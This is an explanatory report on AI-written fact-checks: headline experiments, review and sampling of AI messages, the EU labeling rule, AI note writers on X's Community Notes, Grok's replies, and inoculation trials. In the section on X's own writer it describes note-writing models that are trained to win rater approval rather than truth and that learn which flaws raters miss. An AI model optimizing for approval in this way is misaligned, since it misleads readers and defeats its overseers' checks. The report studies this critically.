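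The researchers divided both sets of participants into four groups. The first saw only the headlines, the second saw a fact-check by ChatGPT under each one, and the third could click a button to reveal ChatGPT's fact-check. The fourth saw fact-checks written by one of the researchers. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, without web search, and the prompt asked only whether the headline was likely to be true.

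ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%. The researchers suspect that the true headlines were too recent for the model to have seen in training.

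Overall, the ChatGPT fact-checks did not improve discernment. Among people who saw them under every headline, the gap between belief in true and false headlines was 4.5 percentage points smaller than in the group with no fact-checks, a difference that could be due to chance. The human-written fact-checks widened the belief gap by 18.1 points and the corresponding gap in sharing by 9.0 points.

The average does not show what happened when ChatGPT was wrong or unsure. The table compares people who saw its fact-check under every headline with people who saw none.

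| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in share who believed it | Change in share who would share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | No clear change | +11.1 points |
| True, unsure | 13 | No clear change | No clear change |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 points | No clear change |
| False, called false | 18 | No clear change | No clear change |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 points | +9.8 points |

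ChatGPT made people less likely to believe true headlines that it wrongly rejected, and more likely to believe and share false headlines that it was unsure about. When unsure, it often said that the event was possible but that it had no information about it, and some readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. These results come from an exploratory analysis and rest on few headlines. The finding about uncertainty depends on only two, so something peculiar to either of them could explain it.

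The 18-point gain from human-written fact-checks mainly shows that correct and clear verdicts help, not that people write better fact-checks than machines. The human-written texts opened with a plain verdict, which was always correct, and commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers also added the group that read them a year later, at the request of reviewers, and did not tell its members who had written the fact-checks, while the other groups knew that theirs came from ChatGPT.

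Nearly all of that gain came from true headlines. The share of people who believed them rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false headlines barely changed. A system that publishes only refutations would miss this benefit.

The optional fact-checks did not help on average either. About half of the people in that group opened most of them, and the rest opened only a few. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened the fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left it closed. People may have opened it mostly for headlines they already believed, so the fact-check didn't necessarily persuade them of the opposite. But the result suggests that a correction behind a button often fails to change the minds of those who click.

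### A newer model with web search

GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and a chatbot with web search should give uncertain answers about recent news less often. He and colleagues ran a comparable test with GPT-5.1 on 705 Americans. Each person rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and then rated the headline again. One chatbot could search only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, but both had instructions to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. Participants in the first experiment used both chatbots, and those in the second chose one.

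| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts worked much better than they had with GPT-3.5, but wrong ones still misled people. Calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. The chatbots helped on average only because they were usually right. Using the numbers from the first experiment, if a chatbot confirmed 90 of 100 true headlines and rejected the other 10, trust would rise by about 0.74 points on average (0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96), but the rejections would still hurt the publishers of those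 10 headlines. The average gain would disappear if the chatbot were right only about half the time.

Political leanings made little difference, except that in the first experiment, people gained less trust in a true headline that did not suit their politics if they also saw the chatbot as politically distant.

The study had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of the change in trust may have come from thinking about a headline again or from trying to please the researchers. But trust mostly moved in the direction of the verdict, even when the verdict was wrong, so the chatbots probably caused most of the change. The test was also fairly easy for a model with web search, because all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, which had already published the answers.

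The two studies found opposite effects when a chatbot was uncertain about false headlines. ChatGPT's doubts made people more likely to believe them, while "unverifiable" verdicts from the newer chatbots lowered trust in the headlines. The wording may explain the difference, since "unverifiable" sounds more like a failed test than "possible" does. For true headlines, the effect of "unverifiable" went in opposite directions in the two experiments. Until someone tests the wording directly, a system that cannot reach a verdict should probably publish nothing and pass the claim to a person.

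### Where people can check

An organization can review the prompt and the fact base once, read every message, read a sample, or publish without reading any messages. The table compares these options by how each error shows up, since the studies above did not compare the options directly.

| What people check | What they can catch | What gets through | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the fact base | Bad instructions, outdated or planted documents, mistakes that would recur in every message | Invented facts in single messages, true claims that the detector flagged | An expert on the subject |
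| Every message | All four errors | Mistakes that the checker doesn't recognize or is too tired to notice | A careful reader for comparing text with source, an expert for the rest |
| A random sample | Common errors, and roughly how common they are | Rare errors, and most wrong messages even when the error is common | The same people |
| Nothing before release | Dead links and missing citations, if software looks for them | Everything else, until a reader complains | Whoever happens to read it |

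Checking only the prompt suits messages that vary little. If the agency approves one answer to the rumor about deaths after vaccination and the model only adjusts the greeting and the length, reviewing that answer covers nearly everything. Checking the prompt covers much less if the model writes new arguments for each post. Linegar and colleagues checked their prompt against a single rumor, and the model's articles on hacking and voting equipment did not answer the stories that readers saw next.

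Reading every message is the safest option, but at five minutes each, 10,000 messages would take one person about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks. Reading them also works only if the reader can recognize the errors. The lay raters in the climate study gave full marks to facts that did not address the myth.

Any careful person can compare a machine-written correction with its source. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the PolitiFact summaries for their 2025 study. One of the researchers and a trained student each compared 100 of the summaries with the original articles, and they agreed on 97. But deciding whether the claim is false, whether the source is current and whether the argument answers the claim takes knowledge of the subject. Checking the vaccine rumor takes someone who understands death rates, and checking the claim about voter rolls takes someone who has run an election.

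The experiments show that a wrong verdict sways readers, and a fluent refutation may sway checkers in the same way if they read it first. It is therefore better to show checkers the claim and the evidence, ask for their verdict, and only then show them the draft. This takes longer, but it is the most direct protection against refuting a true claim.

The professional fact-checkers who rated QRAFT's articles wanted help with each step of their work more than a finished draft. A tool for them would give the passage behind each sentence, with its date and publisher, and mark where evidence is lacking. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes auditable fact-checking systems that keep people involved among the unsolved research problems it lists.

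Publishing corrections without review leaves the public to check them. On X, other users rate a note after someone submits it, which provides some check. An agency that automatically posts replies from its own account has no such check.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the agency reads 300 messages, chosen at random from 10,000, and finds no errors. If 1% of all the messages were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 10,000 is 100 messages, so as many as 100 people could still have received a false correction.

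The exact limit, *p*, is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *n* is the number of messages checked. Dividing 3 by *n* gives an approximation.

| Messages checked, with no errors found | Highest likely error rate | Wrong messages still possible per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Finding even one error raises the limit. With one wrong message in 300, it goes up to about 1.6%, or 160 per 10,000.

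The rule can be applied to the check of the PolitiFact summaries. Neither checker found a major inaccuracy in the 100 summaries, although one marked three as slightly inaccurate. That result would not be surprising even if about 720 of the full collection of 24,451 summaries contained major errors. The check was reasonable for a research project but would be weak for messages that go straight to the public.

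The rule assumes that checkers notice every error. If they miss half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 messages only shows that the error rate is below about 2%. An organization can measure how many errors checkers miss by slipping messages with known mistakes into the sample. If they miss many, it needs better checkers more than a larger sample.

The sample also has to be random, and its results apply only to the messages it was drawn from. If the agency switches models or a new rumor appears, the agency has to check a new sample. DeVerna and colleagues point out that companies can change their models without the user doing anything, so an old result may stop applying without warning.

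Errors that cluster around one rumor are easy to miss in a random sample. Suppose the model has the wrong facts about a new rumor, so all 50 messages about it are false. A random sample of 300 out of 10,000 messages would contain none of those 50 about 22% of the time. It makes sense to sample each rumor separately, or to read every message about a rumor until the answers to it stop changing.

An error rate also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, report that medical AI systems can be highly accurate on average while leaving out clinically important information or failing to refer a patient who needs care. Telling one person with symptoms of a blood clot that clots are a myth could do more harm than misquoting 99 percentages. A person should read every message that could affect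 what people do about their health, even if the agency checks only a sample of the rest.

### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

In the European Union, whether a person reviews a correction also affects what its publisher must disclose. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, organizations and professionals who use AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This would normally include a correction about vaccines or elections. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date, so publishers should treat the duty as binding now.

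An agency can therefore leave out the label if it reads every message and takes responsibility for it, but not if it publishes without reading. If it reads only a sample, it should probably label the rest, since no human has reviewed them. Article 50 itself does not define how thorough a review must be, so some publishers could be tempted to skim the text just to avoid the label.

Labeling a fact-check as AI-assisted may reduce trust less than publishers fear. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (2024) describes three online experiments in which 3,978 people read fact-checks presented as either human-written or AI-assisted. The AI-labeled fact-checks still improved people's ability to tell true from false, even among those who did not already view AI favorably. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when told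 that AI was involved.

In other fields, by contrast, people who learn that a machine wrote a text, such as a health message or an advertisement, tend to view it less favorably, as DeVerna and colleagues note. Fact-checks may be different because many people suspect human fact-checkers of taking sides and think of a machine as neutral. In an earlier experiment by Horne, cited by He and colleagues, people with little trust in news organizations responded more strongly to a warning label from an AI than to labels from other sources. Ordinary fact-checks have the most trouble reaching these people, who may also be the least likely to look for a second opinion when the machine is wrong.

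## Publishing corrections automatically on X

Nearly all the machine-written corrections described so far went to researchers or paid participants. On X, they reach the public in large numbers through Community Notes. Volunteers rate each note, and a program uses the ratings to determine whether X should display it, without an editor's approval. AI accounts began writing notes in September 2025, and within a year they were writing most of the notes people see.

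### How a note gets onto a post

X, then called Twitter, began the Community Notes program as a pilot in January 2021 and started displaying notes under posts in November 2022. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with links to sources. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the program gives it one of three statuses. Everyone sees "helpful" notes under the post, and X doesn't display "not helpful" ones. All other notes "need more ratings", and usually only contributors see them. In practice the program needs about five ratings to reject a note and ten to approve it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program at SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

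The program does not simply count votes, because a large group of like-minded raters could then push through any note it liked. It uses a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. It infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and in practice this viewpoint lines up closely with left and right. It then splits the ratings of a note into a part that viewpoint explains and a part that it doesn't. In simplified form:

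rating = helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose two notes answer the vaccine rumor, and 16 of 20 raters find each one helpful. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, while left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. All 16 left-leaning raters found the first note helpful, and none of the four right-leaning raters did. A score of 0.5 and a slant of −0.5 fit those ratings exactly, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for right-leaning ones. Eight of ten raters on each side found the second note helpful, which gives it a score of 0.8 and no slant. X displays only notes whose score passes a threshold, so the second note is much more likely to appear. The real program also accounts for how generous each rater is and for the average rating across all notes.

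A note can therefore collect dozens of ratings, most of them positive, and still never appear. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of seven months of data by the R Street Institute, a think tank, explains that a separate rule blocks notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines. These notes keep the label "needs more ratings" in case raters from the other side turn up.

Most proposed notes are never displayed. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one, and that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement was over. Displayed notes have a good record, though people wrote the notes in the studies that show this. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, and another that found reposts fell by 46% once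 a note was attached.

### Admission tests, quotas and choice of posts

According to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, X announced in 2025 that developers could build AI note writers, which would have to earn the ability to write notes. X admitted the first one on September 2. A developer connects a program to an interface that supplies posts and accepts notes. Raters can see that an AI wrote a note, but they rate it on the same form as human notes, and the same algorithm scores it.

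A new AI writer first submits practice notes that nobody rates. X checks the latest 50:

- At least 95% must contain links that work.
- A classifier must judge at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on past ratings predicts how raters will like each note. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has displayed, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

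None of these tests checks whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. Some developers have added such a check themselves. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes an early bot that opened the page it was about to cite and had a language model confirm that the text supported the note. Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts began the process and 32 went on to publish notes for rating. Of the 33 that did not, only five failed on the predicted ratings, while the rest either never finished their 50 notes or passed and then published nothing.

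Once admitted, a writer has a daily quota that depends on its "hit rate", which is its helpful notes minus its not helpful ones, divided by all its recent notes. (Notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict don't count.) A bot with 100 notes that count, 15 rated helpful and 5 not helpful, has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. With 22 helpful and 2 not helpful, its rate would be 20% and its limit 500, the maximum. By the same formula the average human contributor scores about 1.4%, because raters reject nearly as many human notes as they approve.

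AI writers must choose posts from four feeds, which X builds from signs that users doubt a post. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, each with requests for a note from several people. The largest has about 24,000 a day, and a single indirect sign is enough to include a post, such as someone asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether it is true. Notes written for posts in the smaller feeds are more likely to be displayed, but posts take longer to reach those feeds. The median post is about ten hours old when it reaches the smallest feed and three hours old when it reaches the largest. Only writers with a good record can use the larger feeds.

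These rules limit what an organization could do with its own bot. The bot can only write notes on existing posts that someone has questioned, so it can debunk but not prebunk. It can also only submit notes that call a post misleading, whereas about 18% of human notes say that a post is *not* misleading. And because approval raises the quota, the organization has an incentive to skip posts on which raters are likely to disagree.

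### Drafts that people revise

In February 2026 X added collaborative notes. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok researches it and drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok selects which suggestions to use in the next version. This process resembles the step-by-step help that professional fact-checkers asked for.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 note versions written by May 5, on 10,600 posts. The last version of a note scored significantly higher than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more, though scores often fell from one version to the next. Grok accepted 38% of suggestions that criticized its sources, the highest rate for any type, but only 1% of those that made value judgments. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

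Even so, X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone. If the 1.8% counts each version separately, counting by post would raise it to 3.3% at most. The main problem was a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, the minimum for a score, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second, so each revision needed many new raters. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next.

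The notes also covered different, and possibly harder, posts, since 77% of the posts had no other note of any kind. The people suggesting edits were mostly experienced contributors with strong political leanings, and 83% of them had already earned the right to write notes themselves. Suggesting edits should be easier than writing a note, but it had not yet brought in many newcomers.

### From a few dozen notes to most of them

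AI writers started slowly. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that by November 2025 an account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had become the site's most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes since the start of September. Growth then sped up sharply in the spring of 2026. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, counted the writers of displayed notes in May, and DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, did the same for September with Indicator's editors.

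| Period | AI writers' share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.2% of all notes (93 notes) | R Street Institute |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 7.4% of all notes, 13.9% of displayed notes | R Street Institute |
| March 2026 | 12.7% of all notes | R Street Institute |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3% of displayed notes, from eight accounts | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 41% of all notes and 52% of displayed notes, from X's own writer alone | Miller and colleagues |
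| September 2026 | 55% of displayed notes, from X's own six accounts alone | DiResta |

The paper and code that Miller and colleagues published in the autumn made it clear that X itself operated the accounts behind most of the displayed notes. In September, X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of all notes by AI writers. Indicator had been mostly wrong in May when it described the people behind the leading accounts as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

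AI-written notes have mostly added to human-written ones. X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. Human contributors wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, with no clear decline while AI output grew. No comparable count covers the months after X's own accounts took over, when people would have had the most reason to stop writing notes.

### Do AI writers write better notes?

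The R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and only 8.9% of human ones. The comparison is unfair to human writers because the AI notes were all on posts that users had already questioned, and the developers had a quota to protect. The human notes were on all kinds of posts, including cryptocurrency spam and posts that contributors considered accurate.

The institute also compared only notes that had received a verdict, to remove the effect of the rating shortage. Raters approved 88.8% of those AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. This is a better measure of quality, but AI and human writers were still answering different posts.

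In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared AI-written and human-written notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was justified and wrote it. GPT-5-mini declined to write on 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find the posts misleading, and on another 7% because there was too little evidence. The AI writer published 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts.

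| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average score, counting only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Displayed, if only those people's ratings had counted | 2.40% | 1.89% |

Human notes did better in practice, though AI notes did better when the same raters judged both. Li and Bakker attribute the difference to timing. Their AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts that had both, 66% of the human notes came first. An early note stays visible for longer and in a better position, so it collects more ratings.

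The number of ratings matters because the algorithm pulls every score toward zero, much as if each note started with a few extra ratings of zero. These lower the score more when a note has few real ratings. With five extra ratings, a note that 8 of 10 raters found helpful would score 8 ÷ 15, or 0.53, and a note that 40 of 50 found helpful would score 40 ÷ 55, or 0.73. In both cases 80% of raters found the note helpful, but only the second would pass a threshold of 0.6.

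The comparison among the same raters removes this effect and slightly favors the AI notes. The difference in scores was statistically significant, but the difference in the share displayed was not, and both shares are tiny because few people had rated every note on a post. Li and Bakker also looked at nearly 22,000 cases in which one person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The person rated the notes equally in 71.0% of these cases, the AI note higher in 15.8%, and the human note higher in 13.2%.

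The advantage of AI notes also depended on raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the center and on the left rated AI notes about 0.1 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. The small gain among right-leaning raters may matter most, because X displays a note only if it appeals to both sides.

Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes, and called them biased or speculative less often. But among raters who found fault with a note, 36.6% said an AI note wasn't needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes. R Street Institute found that this was also the most common complaint about AI notes in general. The AI writer often took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them. Accurate corrections of jokes do little direct harm, but they use up ratings and make the corrector look foolish.

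Li and Bakker's AI writer had its clearest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and little or none on posts about AI-generated images and videos. The vaccine rumor is therefore close to the ideal case for an AI writer, and a new video of a supposed ballot theft is close to the worst.

### X's own writer

The program behind X's accounts, the Community Writer, is built to win approval with as few ratings as possible. Miller and colleagues describe how it works:

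1. **Choosing posts.** A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, based on the text, the author's history and the post's engagement. On the largest feed it discards about 83% of posts.
2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok research the post and write up to three drafts each. One of them has had extra training on what raters found helpful in the past. Either can decline to write.
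3. **Rejecting.** Other models look for drafts that raters will probably dislike, that repeat recent mistakes, or whose sources don't match the pictures in the post.
4. **Deleting.** After publication, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026 the automated writer drafted notes for about 240,000 entries in its queues and submitted notes for about 40,000 of them. X displayed about 3,600 of its notes. It wrote 52% of all displayed notes but received only 22% of contributors' ratings. Of the ratings its notes received, 29% went to notes that X ended up displaying, compared with 17% for notes by the most successful human writers.

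Those numbers show that the writer uses raters' time efficiently, but not necessarily that it writes better notes, because deleting weak notes early saves ratings without improving the notes that remain. DiResta counted deleted notes as well and found that about 9% of the notes from X's accounts were displayed, in line with other leading bots and below some of the most prolific human writers. The writer also benefits from timing, which held back Li and Bakker's bot. X's writer had the first note on 60% of the posts where it competed with anyone else.

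All of these models predict approval, and none is trained directly to predict truth. The two overlap because raters punish bad sources and obvious errors, but they can differ, as with the health notes that users approved despite irrelevant sources. A model that learns to write notes from ratings will also learn which flaws raters miss.

Miller and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that AI and human writers complement each other. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had no AI note. They infer that people who saw an AI note found it good enough and chose not to write their own. That may be true of some people, but others may have given up because the AI submits notes before they can. The data are consistent with both explanations.

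### A note writer for the midterms

Before the 2026 midterms, Renée DiResta, a researcher who has studied election rumors for several election cycles, built an AI note writer for rumors about American elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes the experience. The bot monitors requests for notes about elections and searches for evidence. Several models then sort the posts, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before the bot submits it for rating.

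Finding evidence was the first obstacle. Community Notes requires each note to include a link, but many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and so do social networks. If an election official explains an incident on Facebook, the bot has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker repeats the explanation somewhere it can read. The bot could read official posts on X, but only if DiResta paid for access. X's own note writer finds the same kind of material with Grok's built-in search, and X's engineers don't have to pay for access.

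Sometimes no one has established the facts yet when the rumor spreads. Polling hours are easy to look up, but a bot can't explain a video of a ballot worker doing something odd until someone finds out what the worker was doing. The officials who could find out are busy on election day. In 2020 CISA was in touch with local officials and had the staff to publish explanations quickly. Without such a source, a bot may have nothing to cite even if it recognizes a familiar kind of rumor within minutes.

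The other obstacle was disagreement among raters. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The claim came from a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while it was updating its counts. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that contributors proposed fifty notes correcting the claim and X displayed none of them because raters couldn't agree. By then, fact-checkers, the state's governor and the Associated Press had all disputed the allegations, so the disagreement was not due to a lack of evidence.

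The R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on political topics, compared with 5.7% of human ones. But these averages include many posts on which neither side has much at stake. Both sides have a lot at stake in rumors about stolen elections, and corrections matter most there.

Shortly before the vote, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, collected posts on X that made false claims about the midterms. According to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026), it found notes on 13 of them and none on the other 93.1%. These figures imply a sample of about 190 posts. The posts without notes had drawn millions of interactions, and Elon Musk, who owns X, had shared at least four of the false claims that had no note. NewsGuard picked the posts, so the figure doesn't describe all false posts about the election,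 but it is still a poor result for a system in which AI writers had been active for over a year.

### What raters can and can't do

Raters stop some errors. Columbia Journalism Review looked at notes by AI writers in the autumn of 2025 and found many that were wrong or missed important context. One placed a September 2025 incident after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, and another called Trump a private citizen, but raters kept both from appearing. An unapproved note can still do damage because contributors can see it and take a screenshot, as happened with a mistaken AI note about a video of the "No Kings" protests, whose author later posted a correction.

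This amounts to having thousands of volunteers share the work of reading every message before the public sees it. No agency could afford that many readers. Raters also come from both political sides, which protects against one-sided editing. But they may know nothing about the subject, and they see the note before they have formed their own view.

The most serious limit is raters' time. According to DiResta, 88% of all notes are waiting for more ratings, and that share has hardly changed in three years. More than half of the waiting notes have fewer than ten ratings. R Street Institute calculated that it takes 304 ratings to get one AI note displayed and 908 to get one human note displayed. The extra AI notes have therefore made better use of raters' time than the same number of human notes would have. But they have not made verdicts faster. AI notes that got a verdict waited a median of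 6.0 hours and human notes 6.3, so the delay seems to come from rating rather than writing.

The R Street Institute suggests first showing raters notes from writers whose notes usually succeed, which it estimates could nearly double the number of corrections people see. But those writers are mostly the accounts that already dominate. An independent bot with few ratings would get even fewer, and it can't earn a bigger quota without them.

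Note writing was already concentrated in 2024. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of that year's helpful notes, and the top 7.5% wrote half. But those authors were many separate people who chose different posts and made different mistakes, while six accounts that run on the same software will tend to skip the same posts and mistake the same jokes for serious claims.

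Ownership of the accounts also matters, because Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and X now writes most of the corrections, sets the rules for its competitors and runs the algorithm that scores them all. There are safeguards against abuse. X's automated writer uses the same public interface and quotas as everyone else, and its code, the scoring algorithm and the ratings are all public, which is how DiResta and others could study them. Raters can still reject any note, but they can't approve one that nobody wrote, so if X's writer neglected a subject, only the remaining human authors and small bots could cover it.

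### Grok's replies, which nobody rates first

Many users reply to a post, tag Grok and ask whether it is true instead of waiting for a note. Grok answers in public. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* cites a working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand that counted 447,083 such requests between March and September 2025. The researchers estimate almost 1.4 million requests when they include other ways of asking and a second chatbot, Perplexity.

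*Fact-check?* (2026) compares Grok with Community Notes on 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about. Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of the posts, and X displayed one on 3.3%. Grok gave about 31 answers for every displayed note. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok. Many of the posts without a note were true and did not need one.

Grok can also confirm that a post is true. Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in this sample, more than a quarter of all their notes on the sample. But the notes X displays are nearly always corrections, so readers rarely get the benefit of seeing true posts confirmed.

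Grok replies quickly, but no one reviews its answers first. If it calls a true post false, the person who asked and anyone reading the replies see the wrong answer immediately. Even with web search, Grok misjudges some recent claims, so such mistakes are probably common enough to matter given how many replies it posts. X's note writer runs on models from the same family, but its drafts have to pass several filters and then the raters, and only about 1.5% of those from June appeared under a post. Many of the rest were probably accurate but unlikely to win approval, so this rate doesn't measure how accurate Grok's replies are. Still, X holds back most of what Grok writes as notes, while Grok's replies to the same posts appear at once.

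## Measuring the effect on what people believe

Researchers usually run randomized experiments to find out whether a message makes readers believe a false claim less. Ratings on X instead show whether a note appeals to people on both political sides, and fact-checkers can judge whether a refutation is accurate. Linegar and colleagues have run two large experiments on machine-written inoculation messages, both about rumors in American elections.

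### What a good test includes

To find out whether its message about deaths after vaccination works, the health agency needs a second group, picked at random, that reads a placebo, a text of similar length and style about something else. Asking people about the rumor before and after they read the message isn't enough, because their answers may change for other reasons, as in the test of GPT-5.1's verdicts on headlines.

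An inoculation message should protect people from a rumor they meet later, so both groups should next read an article that makes the full case for the rumor. Without this step, the agency would learn whether its message changes minds but not whether the change lasts after people read the rumor. It also needs to survey the same people again days or weeks later and check that dropouts don't come mostly from one group.

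Finally, the agency has to measure discernment, by asking about true claims as well as the rumor. Biddlestone and colleagues measured it in their test of inoculation videos, and according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, the effects were only about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers often use it to compare studies with different scales.)

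### Articles against five rumors

In August 2024, Linegar and colleagues asked 4,293 registered voters to rate election rumors from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). Some then read the model's inoculation article about one of five rumors, and the others read its placebo article about remote work. Afterward, everyone read a Breitbart article promoting the rumor.

Among people who read the inoculation article, average belief fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, while in the placebo group it rose from 4.89 to 5.32. The inoculation article therefore lowered belief by about half a point compared with the placebo, or 0.23 standard deviations. Nearly all of this effect came from preventing a rise in belief, so a before-and-after survey without a placebo group would have missed it.

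An inoculation message can only be as useful as the rumor is persuasive. The Breitbart article on voter rolls raised belief by 1.01 points in the placebo group (from 4.78 to 5.79) but by only 0.05 among inoculated readers. The article about suspicious late changes in the count did not persuade the placebo group, whose belief fell slightly from 5.21 to 5.07, so inoculation had no increase to prevent. An organization with several rumors to choose from could benefit from first testing which ones convince people.

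Democrats started with the lowest belief, so theirs had the most room to rise. Their average rose from 2.60 to 3.30 after the placebo and the Breitbart article, but only from 2.67 to 2.82 among those who read the inoculation article first. Republicans in the placebo group went from 7.26 to 7.51. The team found no clear difference between the parties in how well inoculation worked, and no sign that it backfired among Republicans.

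About 82% of the participants answered a second survey a week or more later. The effect on belief was smaller by then but still statistically significant. The team called the reduction durable in the preprint, but in the journal abstract they more cautiously described the effects as "persisting, though attenuated, one week later". A single follow-up cannot show how much longer the effects would have lasted.

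The team also reports that the articles increased belief in true statements about elections. This is a good sign because it means readers did not simply become more doubtful of everything. But inoculation articles present facts about election security, so belief in those facts is probably easy for them to increase. A harder test would use a true statement that sounds like a rumor, for example that officials in Antrim County, Michigan, initially reported wrong results.

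### Articles and chatbots just before the election

The second trial began on October 24, 2024, and ended its first round on November 4, the day before the presidential election. Linegar and colleagues recruited 5,432 registered voters, most of whom talked to a chatbot instead of reading an article. One topic was noncitizens voting in Arizona and Nevada, and the other was dead or impossibly old people on the voter rolls. Everyone then read two short published articles that promoted the rumors on their topic. The team surveyed 4,385 of the voters again between November 11 and 15, after the result was known.

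The table compares the two trials. All figures are points on scales from 0 to 10, and each effect is the difference between the inoculated group and the placebo group.

| | Articles, August 2024 | Articles and chatbots, October–November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, placebo group | +0.43 | +0.19 |
| Change in belief, inoculated group | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| Effect on belief, at once | About −0.5 | −0.320 |
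| Effect on belief, at follow-up | Smaller, still significant | −0.200 |
| Effect on confidence in the national vote, at once | +0.189 | +0.163 |
| Effect on confidence in the national vote, at follow-up | Not significant | +0.077, not significant |

The immediate effect in the second trial was about a third of a point and was nearly the same for Democrats, independents and Republicans. The later effect is less certain. Its standard error, the typical variation in an estimate due to chance, was 0.079, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.35, which means the effect may have faded a lot or hardly at all.

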